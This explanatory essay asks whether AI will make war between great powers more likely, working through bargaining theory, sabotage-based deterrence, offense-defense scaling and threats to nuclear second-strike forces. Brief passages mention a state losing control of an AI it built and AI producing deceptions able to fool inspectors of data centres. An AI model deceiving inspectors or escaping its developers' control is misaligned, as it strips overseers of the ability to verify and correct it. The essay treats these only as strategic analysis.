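# Is enough known to say whether AI will make war between great powers more likely?

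## What the doubt about AI and great-power war says

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines doing tasks that people used to think required human intelligence. Armed forces want to use it to find patterns in sensor data, coordinate units, advise commanders and run vehicles without crews. Governments also expect it to make their economies grow. Researchers in international security have therefore asked how AI will affect the risk of war between the most powerful states, and much of their published work describes dangers.

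In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) made the modest claim that nobody yet knew enough to say whether AI would make war between great powers more likely. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was speaking in London to members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good.

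### The routes to war, and the reservation

Garfinkel thought it very likely that countries would compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, and that the competition might sharpen as the applications came to matter more. He then listed several ways in which this could end badly:

- Shifts in power. AI may change which countries are strong relative to which others, and many people in international security think that wars become especially likely at such times.
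- Accidental escalation. New military technology could raise the odds that an incident grows into a war that neither government chose.
- Easier attack. The technology could favour offence over defence, which makes striking more attractive and waiting more dangerous.
- Misperception. While technology changes fast, governments struggle to work out how to use it and how to read what their adversaries are doing with it.
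- Damaged domestic institutions. Unemployment or inequality could weaken a country's politics, and the trouble could spread abroad.

He also included terrorism, since some AI applications might let small groups cause great harm. Terrorism is relevant to war between great powers only if an attack draws states into a conflict.

Garfinkel called many of these concerns "plausible and very clearly important" and said they deserved far more attention than they were getting. Then came his reservation: "we shouldn't really take it for granted that AI will be destabilizing." Researchers had barely studied the risks, so there was no basis for feeling very confident one way or the other. (He had another reservation, that even a good deal of instability may leave no lasting mark on the future.)

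This doubt is about the state of the evidence, and it doesn't imply that AI is harmless or that the odds are even. Garfinkel said he put more weight on instability than when he first became interested in AI, and that this might be a case of "justification drift", in which people keep their interest in a cause while their reasons for it change. He still thought AI safety and governance a promising field to work in, partly because he guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on it with a focus on the very long term.

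Garfinkel returned to the point in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published in 2020. He said that many of these risks had been argued only in short articles, and he advised studying them in depth and checking them against history. He had recorded the interview about a year before it came out, as he mentioned in an online question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. His slides *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, linked from the interview, give some idea of the literature he had to work with. They cite three works for the worry that AI raises the risk of great-power war, all from 2018.

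History matters here because a route to war can look convincing in theory and turn out to have had little effect in practice. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), Garfinkel explained why the historical evidence is hard to interpret. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much shifts in power and military technology contribute to war, and nobody can rerun 1914 without a rising Germany. He also gave an example that runs counter to his worries, the fairly conventional view that nuclear weapons made the Cold War less likely to turn into open war. He found this plausible, but also hard to prove.

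The nuclear example matters because thin research does not by itself justify doubt. If every known mechanism pushed towards war, one could be fairly sure of the direction without many studies. But Garfinkel drew up his list to explain why a person might be worried enough to work on AI, so it would leave out stabilising effects, however many exist. The doubt therefore depends on whether AI also has stabilising effects, and whether they are nearly as large as the effects that push towards war.

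### Why longtermists care about great powers

A great power here means a state with the military and economic strength to fight any other state, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. There is no standard definition or list, as *Great power conflict* points out. It was published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. 80,000 Hours also counts India, because it thinks India's foreign policy could have very long-term effects too. Including India makes little difference for most purposes, but it means that a war between China and India would count as a great-power war.

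Garfinkel was addressing people who hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority. A longtermist compares dangers partly by how far their consequences reach, and most wars, terrible as they are, leave the course of humanity much as it was. War between great powers might not. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons:

- Tension between great powers makes other dangers worse even if no war comes. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but their rivalry produced tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and research into biological weapons.
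- A war could escalate so far that humanity never recovers. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) directly due to war in the next century at somewhere between 0.05% and 2%, which is a very wide range and openly a guess.
- A war well short of that could still redraw international institutions and the balance of power, much as the Second World War did, and so put the world on a different path.

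Tse (2018) made a similar case in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* at the same London conference, stressing the use of nuclear weapons and the rushed development of other unsafe technology. Garfinkel likewise acknowledges in his slides that instability can cause harm indirectly, by leaving people less able to manage other existential risks.

### Four questions that people run together

Someone who says "AI is destabilising" could be answering any of these:

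1. Can AI cause instability by some route?
2. Does AI raise or lower the risk overall?
3. By how much?
4. Is that enough to justify doing something about it?

Garfinkel's doubt is about the overall direction. He granted that plausible routes exist.

Here, "destabilising" means raising the probability or expected severity of war between great powers, compared with the same world with less AI, and "stabilising" means lowering it. The net effect is the sum of all AI's effects on that risk. A single sound argument can show that one of these effects exists, but it can't establish the net effect, which depends on all of them.

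Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a great-power war over the next thirty years would be 20% if AI did not advance. Better tracking of missile submarines then adds 3 percentage points, because governments fear losing their ability to retaliate. Better intelligence about rivals subtracts 4, because fewer leaders start wars they would lose. The chance of war falls to 19%, so AI makes war less likely overall even though the warnings about submarine tracking were right.

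The same figures show that whether to act is a separate question from whether AI makes war more likely overall. If someone finds a way to keep the submarines hidden, the chance of war drops to 16%, which is worth achieving whether AI's net effect is good or bad. Someone could also be certain that AI makes war much more likely and still have nothing useful to do about it. Garfinkel compared this to the position of an Englishman in 1780 who foresees the Industrial Revolution. He would have been right that industry was about to change the world, but it's hard to say what he could have done to make it go better in ways that would last until now.

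Probability and severity can also part company. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that technological advances have made war less likely to break out but deadlier when it does, which leaves the overall effect ambiguous. The natural way to combine the two is to multiply them. If *p* is the probability of war and *s* its expected severity, the net effect is

*p*(with AI) × *s*(with AI) − *p*(less AI) × *s*(less AI),

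and AI is destabilising on balance if the result is positive. Suppose AI halves the chance of war from 20% to 10% but raises the expected toll from 10 million deaths to 40 million. Expected deaths go from 2 million to 4 million, so AI has doubled the harm while making war rarer. A longtermist might find even this too kind, since the worst wars could cost the future more than their death tolls suggest.

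### Compared with what, and over which years

"The same world with less AI" could mean at least three different worlds, and whether AI makes great-power war more likely can depend on which one people have in mind.

One comparison is with a world in which AI stops improving at some lower level of ability. This is the natural comparison for the worry that AI makes attack easier, because a technology that helps attackers more than defenders keeps doing so for as long as it exists and nobody finds a way to counter it.

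Another possible comparison is with a world that gets the same AI more slowly. The worry about misperception matters most in this comparison because it is about pace. Governments that have twenty years to learn what a system can do will presumably make fewer mistakes about it than governments that have two. Someone could consistently believe that AI is destabilising compared with slower AI but stabilising compared with no AI.

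The same amount of AI could affect the risk of war differently depending on which states have it, so the effect of "more AI" can't be usefully assessed without specifying whose. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes the danger to a gap between rivals. If that is right, more AI could reduce the risk if it goes to the state that is behind, and increase it if it goes to the state that is ahead.

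American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are an awkward case for all three. Garfinkel suggested in the Hear This Idea interview that they may already have raised the risk of war slightly, by adding to tension and by reducing the economic damage China would suffer from invading Taiwan. The restrictions are meant to leave China with less AI. Their effects on the risk of war count as effects of AI if the comparison is with a world in which nobody cares about AI, but as effects of the policy if the comparison is with a world in which both countries have AI and trade chips freely.

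Choosing a different period can also reverse the answer. The Industrial Revolution caused temporary upheavals, such as the mass movement of workers into cities, but it also changed the world permanently. Garfinkel draws this distinction in the same interview, and it applies to war too. A scramble in which one country overtakes another would be part of the transition, while any effect AI has on the balance between attack and defence could last much longer.

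More invented figures: let the risk of great-power war be 1% a year without further AI. With it, the risk is 2% a year for a turbulent first decade and 0.8% a year after that. Over the first decade AI nearly doubles the chance of at least one war, from about 10% to 18%. Over the whole century it lowers that chance, from about 63% to 60%. Two people could accept every one of these numbers and disagree about whether AI is destabilising, one of them thinking about the 2030s and the other about 2100. (The longtermist has a reason to side with the first, since a bad enough war in the first decade might mean that the calmer decades never come.)

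### Which AI

Today's military AI identifies objects in images, sorts intelligence, flies drones and helps staff officers draft and plan. In his slides, Garfinkel sets present-day systems aside and considers what happens if the field achieves what most of its researchers expect, which is systems that can collectively perform any cognitive task a person can. He calls this "human-substitute AI".

The difference matters for nearly every route on his list. A better image classifier might help an army find missile launchers, but it won't by itself make a country's economy grow several times faster than its rival's, as AI that replaces most human workers and researchers might. 80,000 Hours suggests that such AI could speed up economic growth to an unprecedented rate and upset the balance of power, and that a country which fears its rival is on the verge of this may feel driven to strike first.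 That shift in power would be far larger than any that drones or targeting software are likely to cause.

The evidence is mostly about existing systems, because researchers can observe and test them. Some studies limit themselves to such systems on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), for example, covers algorithms built for specific tasks and leaves out general AI. Yet much of the longtermist worry is about AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Findings about task-specific systems may be relevant to that kind of AI, but anyone who claims that they carry over, or that they don't, needs to argue for it.

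### How sure is sure enough

Garfinkel spoke of feeling "very confident" without giving a number. High confidence here means at least a 90% probability that the net effect has a given direction. That figure is a working convention, and 85% or 95% would do nearly as well, but having a number makes his claim testable. The claim holds unless the evidence supports a probability of at least 90% that AI is destabilising, or at least 90% that it is stabilising.

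A person can agree with Garfinkel that the question is open and still hold quite a strong opinion on it. For example, they might think it 75% likely that AI raises the risk of great-power war and be worried, perhaps rightly.

The 90% does not measure the probability of war or the size of AI's effect on it. One analyst might be 95% sure that AI is destabilising but see little cause for alarm, because they think it raises the chance of war only from 20% to 20.5%. Another might be only 60% sure but fear that, if AI is destabilising, it doubles the chance of war.

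### What researchers have done since

The literature has grown beyond a few short articles. The works Horowitz cites include a 2018 study by Geist and Lohn for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war; a 2020 RAND report on military uses of AI; and a 2020 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on AI and nuclear risk. His own article belongs to a collection, introduced by *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that includes essays on the psychology of leaders in a crisis. Some authors have revisited their own work, as Scharre and Depp did in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), two years after their first article on the subject.

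Researchers also now use more methods. Theorists have applied existing models of bargaining and deterrence to AI. Others have studied past wars, weapons and near misses, as Garfinkel advised. Experimenters have run surveys and wargames with people, and have had language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) play the leaders of states in simulated crises. Forecasters have estimated the probability of war. There is also now some public record of how the great powers use AI.

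## Bargaining theory: how AI could make war more or less likely

Most of the routes to war on Garfinkel's list are reasons why a government might want to fight, such as a rival being about to overtake it or a new weapon giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. Political scientists who study bargaining think these reasons only partly explain war. Both sides lose lives and money by fighting, and both know it, so they would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents them from reaching that agreement.

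Fearon treated each state as a single rational decision-maker, though he didn't believe that real states always behave that way. He thought that leaders' biases matter, as does their ability to gain from a war while other people suffer its harms, but he first wanted to know whether war could happen without either.

### Why a deal should exist

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each state $20. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets the whole $100. War is then worth an average of $30 to each state ($50 minus the $20 cost), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

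More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let state A win a war with probability *p*, and let the war harm A by an amount *a* and B by an amount *b*. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range.

The width of the range is *a* + *b*, which doesn't depend on *p*. If AI makes A much stronger and both governments can see this, A should get a better deal, and there is still no reason to fight. So showing that AI will shift the balance of power isn't enough to show that it will cause a war.

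Fearon measures the losses from fighting against the value of what the winner gets. AI could narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war by reducing those losses, for instance by putting fewer soldiers at risk, or by making the prize more valuable while those losses stay the same.

Fearon found three things that could keep rational states from settling within the range: private information, commitment problems and stakes that nobody can divide.

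### Private information

Each government knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other doesn't. If both sides in the $100 example felt sure of winning, each would hold out for at least $80, and no split could satisfy both. Talking may not resolve this, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Proving its strength is also difficult, because a government that explains how it plans to win makes the plan less likely to work.

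AI can make this worse because much of it is software. Satellite photographs can show a rival's tanks, but not how good its planning systems or hacking tools are. A government that demonstrates a hacking tool also shows its rival which vulnerability to fix. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also worry about a "fog of war machine", AI that generates deceptions elaborate enough to mask a state's intentions or capabilities.

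AI could also ease the problem. It may help intelligence agencies interpret what they collect, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using it for inspections. An AI system could examine the code running in a rival's data centre and report only whether the facility is keeping to an agreement. This would be harder for human inspectors, who might learn secrets and leak them.

Better intelligence does not necessarily lower the risk of war. In the $100 example, war still costs each side $20, but A now makes B an offer without knowing how strong B is. A weak B would win a war with probability 0.4, so it accepts $20 or more. A strong B would win with probability 0.7, so it accepts only $50 or more. If A offers $50, peace is guaranteed and A keeps $50. If A offers $20, A keeps $80 if B is weak, but if B is strong they fight, and the war is worth an average of $10 to A. The lower offer is better for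 A on average if A thinks the chance that B is strong is less than about 43%.

If A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, it plays safe and there is no war. If A then gets an AI-assisted intelligence service that judges B's strength correctly 80% of the time, it will make the low offer whenever the service reports that B is weak, which happens half the time. One in five of those reports is wrong and leads to war, so the overall risk of war rises from zero to 10%. An infallible service would bring it back to zero. But if A had been 75% sure from the start that B was weak, it would have made the low offer even without the service and run a 25% risk of war. The same service would have cut that risk to 5%.

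The figures are invented, but the trade-off between risk and return is standard, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes it in much the same terms. The paper also gives another reason to doubt that information always brings peace. For much of the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted. By the time war came, Britain was much surer, and had learned that it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

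Fearon himself wondered how often secrets about military strength cause wars. If they often did, leaders who saw a rival stand firm in a crisis would sometimes become less confident of winning, but he knew of no clear case of this. He thought governments with much the same information might reach different conclusions because war is so complicated. Weapons that haven't been used in battle give them more to disagree about. AI that could predict the course of a war would reduce this disagreement, but only if both sides trusted it.

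### Commitment problems

Two states can agree on all the facts, including their relative strength, and still fail to reach a deal because one of them will later have a reason to break it. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. This commitment problem can lead to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still has the chance.

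Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He rejects the usual explanation, that the state fears being attacked later, because a later war would hurt the rival too.

A small model shows when that fear is strong enough. A rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and both value the two periods equally. They can fight in either period, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. War causes a one-time loss of *r* for the rising state and *d* for the declining state. The rising state's probability of winning is *p*1 in the first period and rises to *p*2 in the second.

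1. In the second period the rising state can get *p*2 − *r* by fighting, so it will never settle for less. The most it can credibly promise to leave its rival is 1 − *p*2 + *r*.
2. In the first period it can give its rival the whole prize, which is worth 1. The declining state therefore can't hope for more than 2 − *p*2 + *r* from peace.
3. If the declining state attacks at once, it wins the prize for both periods with probability 1 − *p*1. Attacking is worth 2(1 − *p*1) − *d*.
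4. It attacks if this is more than the best available peace, and that is the case when *p*2 − 2*p*1 > *r* + *d*.

This is a two-period version of Powell's general condition for bargaining to fail, which is that power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

If *p*1 is 0.3, *p*2 is 0.8 and the cost of war is 0.05 to each side, attacking at once is worth 1.35 to the declining state and the best peace is worth 1.25, so it attacks. The condition is met because 0.2 is greater than 0.1.

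Yet both states would prefer a deal to war if it gave the declining state a total of 1.4 and the rising state 0.6. The rising state would agree to this because it can expect only 0.55 from the war. But the deal would give it at most 0.6 in the second period, when it could get 0.75 by fighting, so the declining state knows that it cannot rely on the rising state to keep the deal.

Peace becomes possible if war costs each side 0.15, because 0.2 is less than 0.3. It also becomes possible at the old costs if the rising state's chances increase only to 0.65, because 0.05 is less than 0.1.

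The condition shows only whether peace is possible, because it assumes that the rising state offers the best terms it can credibly offer. In Fearon's own version, the rising state drives the hardest bargain it can once it is strong. If it does that here, the declining state attacks whenever *p*2 is more than twice *p*1, and all three of these examples end in war.

The short horizon also makes peace look more likely than it does in a longer game. With only two periods, states that start out level never fight, because the rising state's chances can't more than double. Powell also analyzes a game that goes on indefinitely, between states that care almost as much about the future as about the present. In that game, if war permanently destroys 10% of the prize, a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in one state's chance of winning is enough to cause a preventive war, but a rise to 0.6 isn't. This version is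 probably more relevant to two countries as closely matched as the United States and China.

### What AI does to the terms

People who worry about AI shifting power usually have *p*2 in mind, but AI could also change every other term in the condition.

| Case | *p*1 | *p*2 | Cost of war to each side | *p*2 − 2*p*1 | Combined costs | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise, cheap war | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |
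| Large rise, costly war | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Smaller rise, cheap war | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Part of the rise comes early | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Very large rise, fairly costly war | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.24 | No |

Suppose that with less AI the world would be in the third row, where peace is possible, and that AI speeds up the rising state's growth, raising *p*2 from 0.65 to 0.8. If nothing else changes, the declining state attacks. But AI may also make war more destructive, for instance through cyberattacks on power grids. If it doubles the cost to each side, from 0.05 to 0.1, the condition is exactly at the borderline, and any higher cost keeps peace possible. If machines replace soldiers and the cost falls, peace becomes even harder to keep.

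AI that helps the declining state keep up lowers *p*2 and so removes a reason for war. If both states acquire the same systems at about the same time, *p*2 may hardly change.

Between nuclear powers, the largest cost of war is nuclear retaliation. The left side of the condition can never exceed 1, so no shift in power makes a preventive war worthwhile if each state is sure that the other can retaliate and the damage would outweigh the value of the prize.

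### First strikes and strategic resources

Preventive war is one of three commitment problems that Fearon describes. Another arises when each side does much better by attacking first. If A would win with probability 0.6 when it struck first and 0.4 when B did, peace would be stable only if the combined costs of war were greater than the difference of 0.2. Otherwise, at least one side would gain from a surprise attack. AI would widen the difference if it could find hidden missile launchers or disable an enemy's command network, and narrow it if it helped forces survive and recover from a surprise attack.

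Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself, since governments that go to war have usually lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought this advantage narrows the bargaining range and so makes other problems harder to solve.

He also noticed that "offensive advantage" can mean three different things. If it means that a state is more likely to win when it attacks than when it defends, there is a commitment problem. If it means that a state suffers smaller losses when it attacks than when it defends, the bargaining range narrows, but this doesn't create a commitment problem. If it means that wars end in total victory or total defeat more often than in stalemate, war may even become less likely, because a state that cares above all about survival won't want to risk total defeat. So the claim that AI favours attackers could imply that war is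 more likely or less likely, depending on which meaning is intended.

The remaining commitment problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it didn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Advanced chips could create a similar problem, because a government that concedes them may later face a stronger opponent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on how many of these chips it has, and they note that Taiwan is central to making them.

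However, Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession shifts the military balance by a large amount. Countries can trade chips in small batches, but they can't divide Taiwan this way.

In Fearon's model, a rising state may also benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, so that its rival has less reason to attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. A country ahead in AI could likewise share computing power, or accept a ceiling on its data centres and let AI inspectors check them. American export controls on chips have roughly the opposite purpose. Inspections wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat, but they could give the other side time to respond before the balance had shifted very far.

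### Stakes that nobody can divide

States that back rival candidates for a throne may find no compromise that both prefer to war, because only one candidate can sit on it. Fearon accepted the logic of this explanation for war but thought it rarely applied. Most disputes have many parts, and states can link one issue to another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Even when only two outcomes are possible, the parties can draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts.

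Powell argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. If A would win a war over such a prize with probability 0.6, both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds than to fight. They don't because neither can trust the other to hand over the prize if it loses.

AI could create a stake of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sole possession of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might give a state a "strategic monopoly" and leave its rivals at its mercy. Two countries can't divide such a monopoly between them. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasons for war to very rapid progress in AI, adds that national pride may lead leaders to refuse to give up any autonomy, even when the world needs them to coordinate. The essay describes pride as a possible contributing factor,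 but not one likely to cause a war alone.

In other respects AI ought to make compromise easier. A government can share computing time and access to AI systems in any proportion. If AI makes countries much richer, they can also afford larger side payments. How much this helps depends on whether they can offer each other the new wealth or are quarrelling over it. If they are quarrelling over it, the new wealth makes victory more valuable and the losses from war small by comparison.

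### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on the danger of preventive attack. They imagine a state that automates AI research by running 10,000 copies of a system that works a hundred times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, the state would make a decade of progress in a year. It might then gain a strategic monopoly or lose control of what it had built. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would try to stop the project before it was finished.

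Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions a state could take against a rival's AI projects. It begins with espionage and goes on to secret tampering with the training of a system, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think defence is close to hopeless. Putting a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

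From this they infer that no state will dare to make an outright bid for superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. In the terms of the two-period model, sabotage lets the declining state keep *p*2 close to *p*1 with little loss, so it no longer has to choose between war and decline. If they are right, states may avoid the worst consequences of a race without a treaty.

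However, the obstacles to bargaining return in a new form. A state must decide when a rival's project has become dangerous, and a data centre that trains a superintelligence may look much like one that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections for this reason. But if AI can generate deceptions as convincing as they fear, it could fool the inspectors.

Secrecy is also in tension with deterrence. The paper recommends that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, but also that attacks leave few traces, which is feasible because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. Sabotage won't deter a government that never discovers it, and a government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for an ordinary bug. As Fearon argues about war plans, describing the threat in enough detail to make it convincing could also help the target defend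 itself.

The nuclear comparison has an important weakness. Governments don't use nuclear weapons because doing so would be catastrophic for them too, but sabotage is supposed to be easy and fairly safe, which gives states a reason to carry it out as well as threaten it. Each act of sabotage would be an attack by one great power on another, and the victim might escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as a precedent, but Iran is not a great power.

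The paper predicts that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in "extreme escalation". It also suggests ways to contain a conflict, such as building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. In this account, the bid for superintelligence is destabilising, but the fear of sabotage is stabilising. Which effect is larger depends on how reliably sabotage works and how calmly its victims react, and both are hard to know before somebody tries it.

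### More investment can favour attack and then defence

Garfinkel worries that AI will make attack easier, but his own work with Dafoe complicates this. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attacker and defender increase their investment in the same proportion. Much of AI's effect may be equivalent to more investment by both sides, because AI and robotics will in effect let armies deploy more weapons and hackers find more software flaws.

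Their simplest example is a search for flaws in the defender's software. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it as well. If the software contains *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to end up with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. Let there be ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, it has 2.5. At eight each the figure is down to 1.6, and at ten each it is zero. Both sides have made the same effort throughout, and the extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

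Ground invasions follow the same pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a border with ten points where an attack might come. To break through at a point, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there, and neither army can usefully use more than one unit of force at any point. The defender has to cover all ten points, while the attacker can concentrate on a few. If each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. That rises to 1.2 with two units each, then falls to 0.8 with four each and to zero with five each.

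In both cases, more resources at first let the attacker exploit more gaps. But there are only so many points or flaws, so the defender eventually covers nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably doesn't hold for missile defence.

So AI could favour attack for some years and defence after that, without any change in the kind of technology. This doesn't show where software is on the curve now, and they called the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. Automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender from the start. They expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run if the tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

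Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic, at least about power grids and water systems. Operators of these systems can take years to repair a known flaw, because they can't interrupt the service or because the firm that wrote the software no longer exists. This is a good objection to applying the model there, since the model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. The objection is weaker for software that gets frequent updates, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge for web browsers.

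Even if AI were known to favour attack, its effect on war would be unclear. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that scholars disagree about this, and take no side themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with few arms. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that do break out are large. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less destructive, though this may not hold for a war that turned nuclear. A shift towards attack could therefore make states better or worse off, depending on where they started, and could make war more frequent but less severe.

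### From conditions to a direction

Bargaining theory implies that AI would be most dangerous if it were about to give one state a large and sudden gain in power, the state's rival could see this coming and still prevent it by force with tolerable losses, and no agreement open to inspection could limit it. Rivals would have far less reason to fight if AI arrived gradually, spread quickly between them and left war as damaging as before. Governments can use these results to decide what to watch. The theory also implies that a shift in power leads to war only if other things go wrong too.

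To know the overall direction of AI's effect, one would have to know how large these changes will be. In the examples above, a difference of a few hundredths in the cost of war was enough to reverse the outcome, and nobody can estimate the real quantities nearly that precisely. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report, examines how AI could affect the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. All four affect who would win a war and at what cost. The report's assessment is only preliminary, because researchers are still beginning to understand how AI will change warfighting.

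Better measurements would help only up to a point. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. AI could still change the odds, but some of the ways it might do so lie outside Fearon's theory. His model leaves out voters, unemployment and panic among generals, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will damage a country's institutions or lead its officers to misjudge a warning.

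## Deterrence theory: AI, nuclear retaliation and false alarms

According to bargaining theory, two nuclear powers have no reason to fight a preventive war if each is sure that the other could retaliate. AI might make them less sure of that. It might also lead a government to retaliate for an attack that never happened, or help it recognise a false alarm in time.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. The size of its arsenal matters less than how many weapons would survive and whether anyone could still order their use. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, called mobile launchers. Britain relies only on submarines.

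In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to remove this capability. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left.

If every nuclear power has a second-strike capability and trusts it, none should feel pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Specialists call this strategic stability. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war is still possible under strategic stability, because a government may deliberately decide that its core interests are worth fighting for.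 So AI could make great-power war more likely without weakening strategic stability.

Second-strike capability also limits what a state can do with superior strength. Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on "the balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run greater risks for it. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters Russia cares enough about. If this remains true, a country that falls behind in AI has less to fear from staying at peace, and so less reason to start a war before it becomes too weak to fight.

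### Finding hidden forces

AI looks well suited to tracking mobile missile launchers. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Pictures of the launchers are easy to find, since China parades many of them through Beijing. Engineers could use these pictures to train a system that narrows the area where each launcher might be. In most unclassified models of an attack on the launchers, the attacker bombards that whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

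The older a satellite sighting of a mobile launcher is, the larger the area the launcher could be in. If a satellite saw it 15 minutes ago and it drives at 40 km/h, it could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres (ignoring the fact that launchers tend to stay on roads). If AI cuts the delay to five minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. The defender can enlarge the area by driving faster, since doubling the speed quadruples it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention faster driving as one of several low-tech countermeasures, along with decoys and netting over the roads. Horowitz adds that after finding a launcher, the attacker must still get its position to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives.

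Submarines are harder to find. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up surface wakes. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean. However, radar hardly penetrates seawater, background noise distorts and drowns out sound, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Underwater drones run short of power and can't communicate far without revealing their position. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys, or use sensors to guard the waters where its submarines patrol.

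If tracking gave an attacker a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, independently of the others, five would survive on average. The chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

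Even 95% is hard to reach, because several steps have to succeed. If finding a launcher, tracking it, passing on its position and hitting it each work 99% of the time, the attacker destroys it only 96% of the time, and the chance of destroying all 100 is less than 2%. The arsenal also includes submarines and silos. If the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying all the weapons of each type, its chance of destroying the whole arsenal is only 73%.

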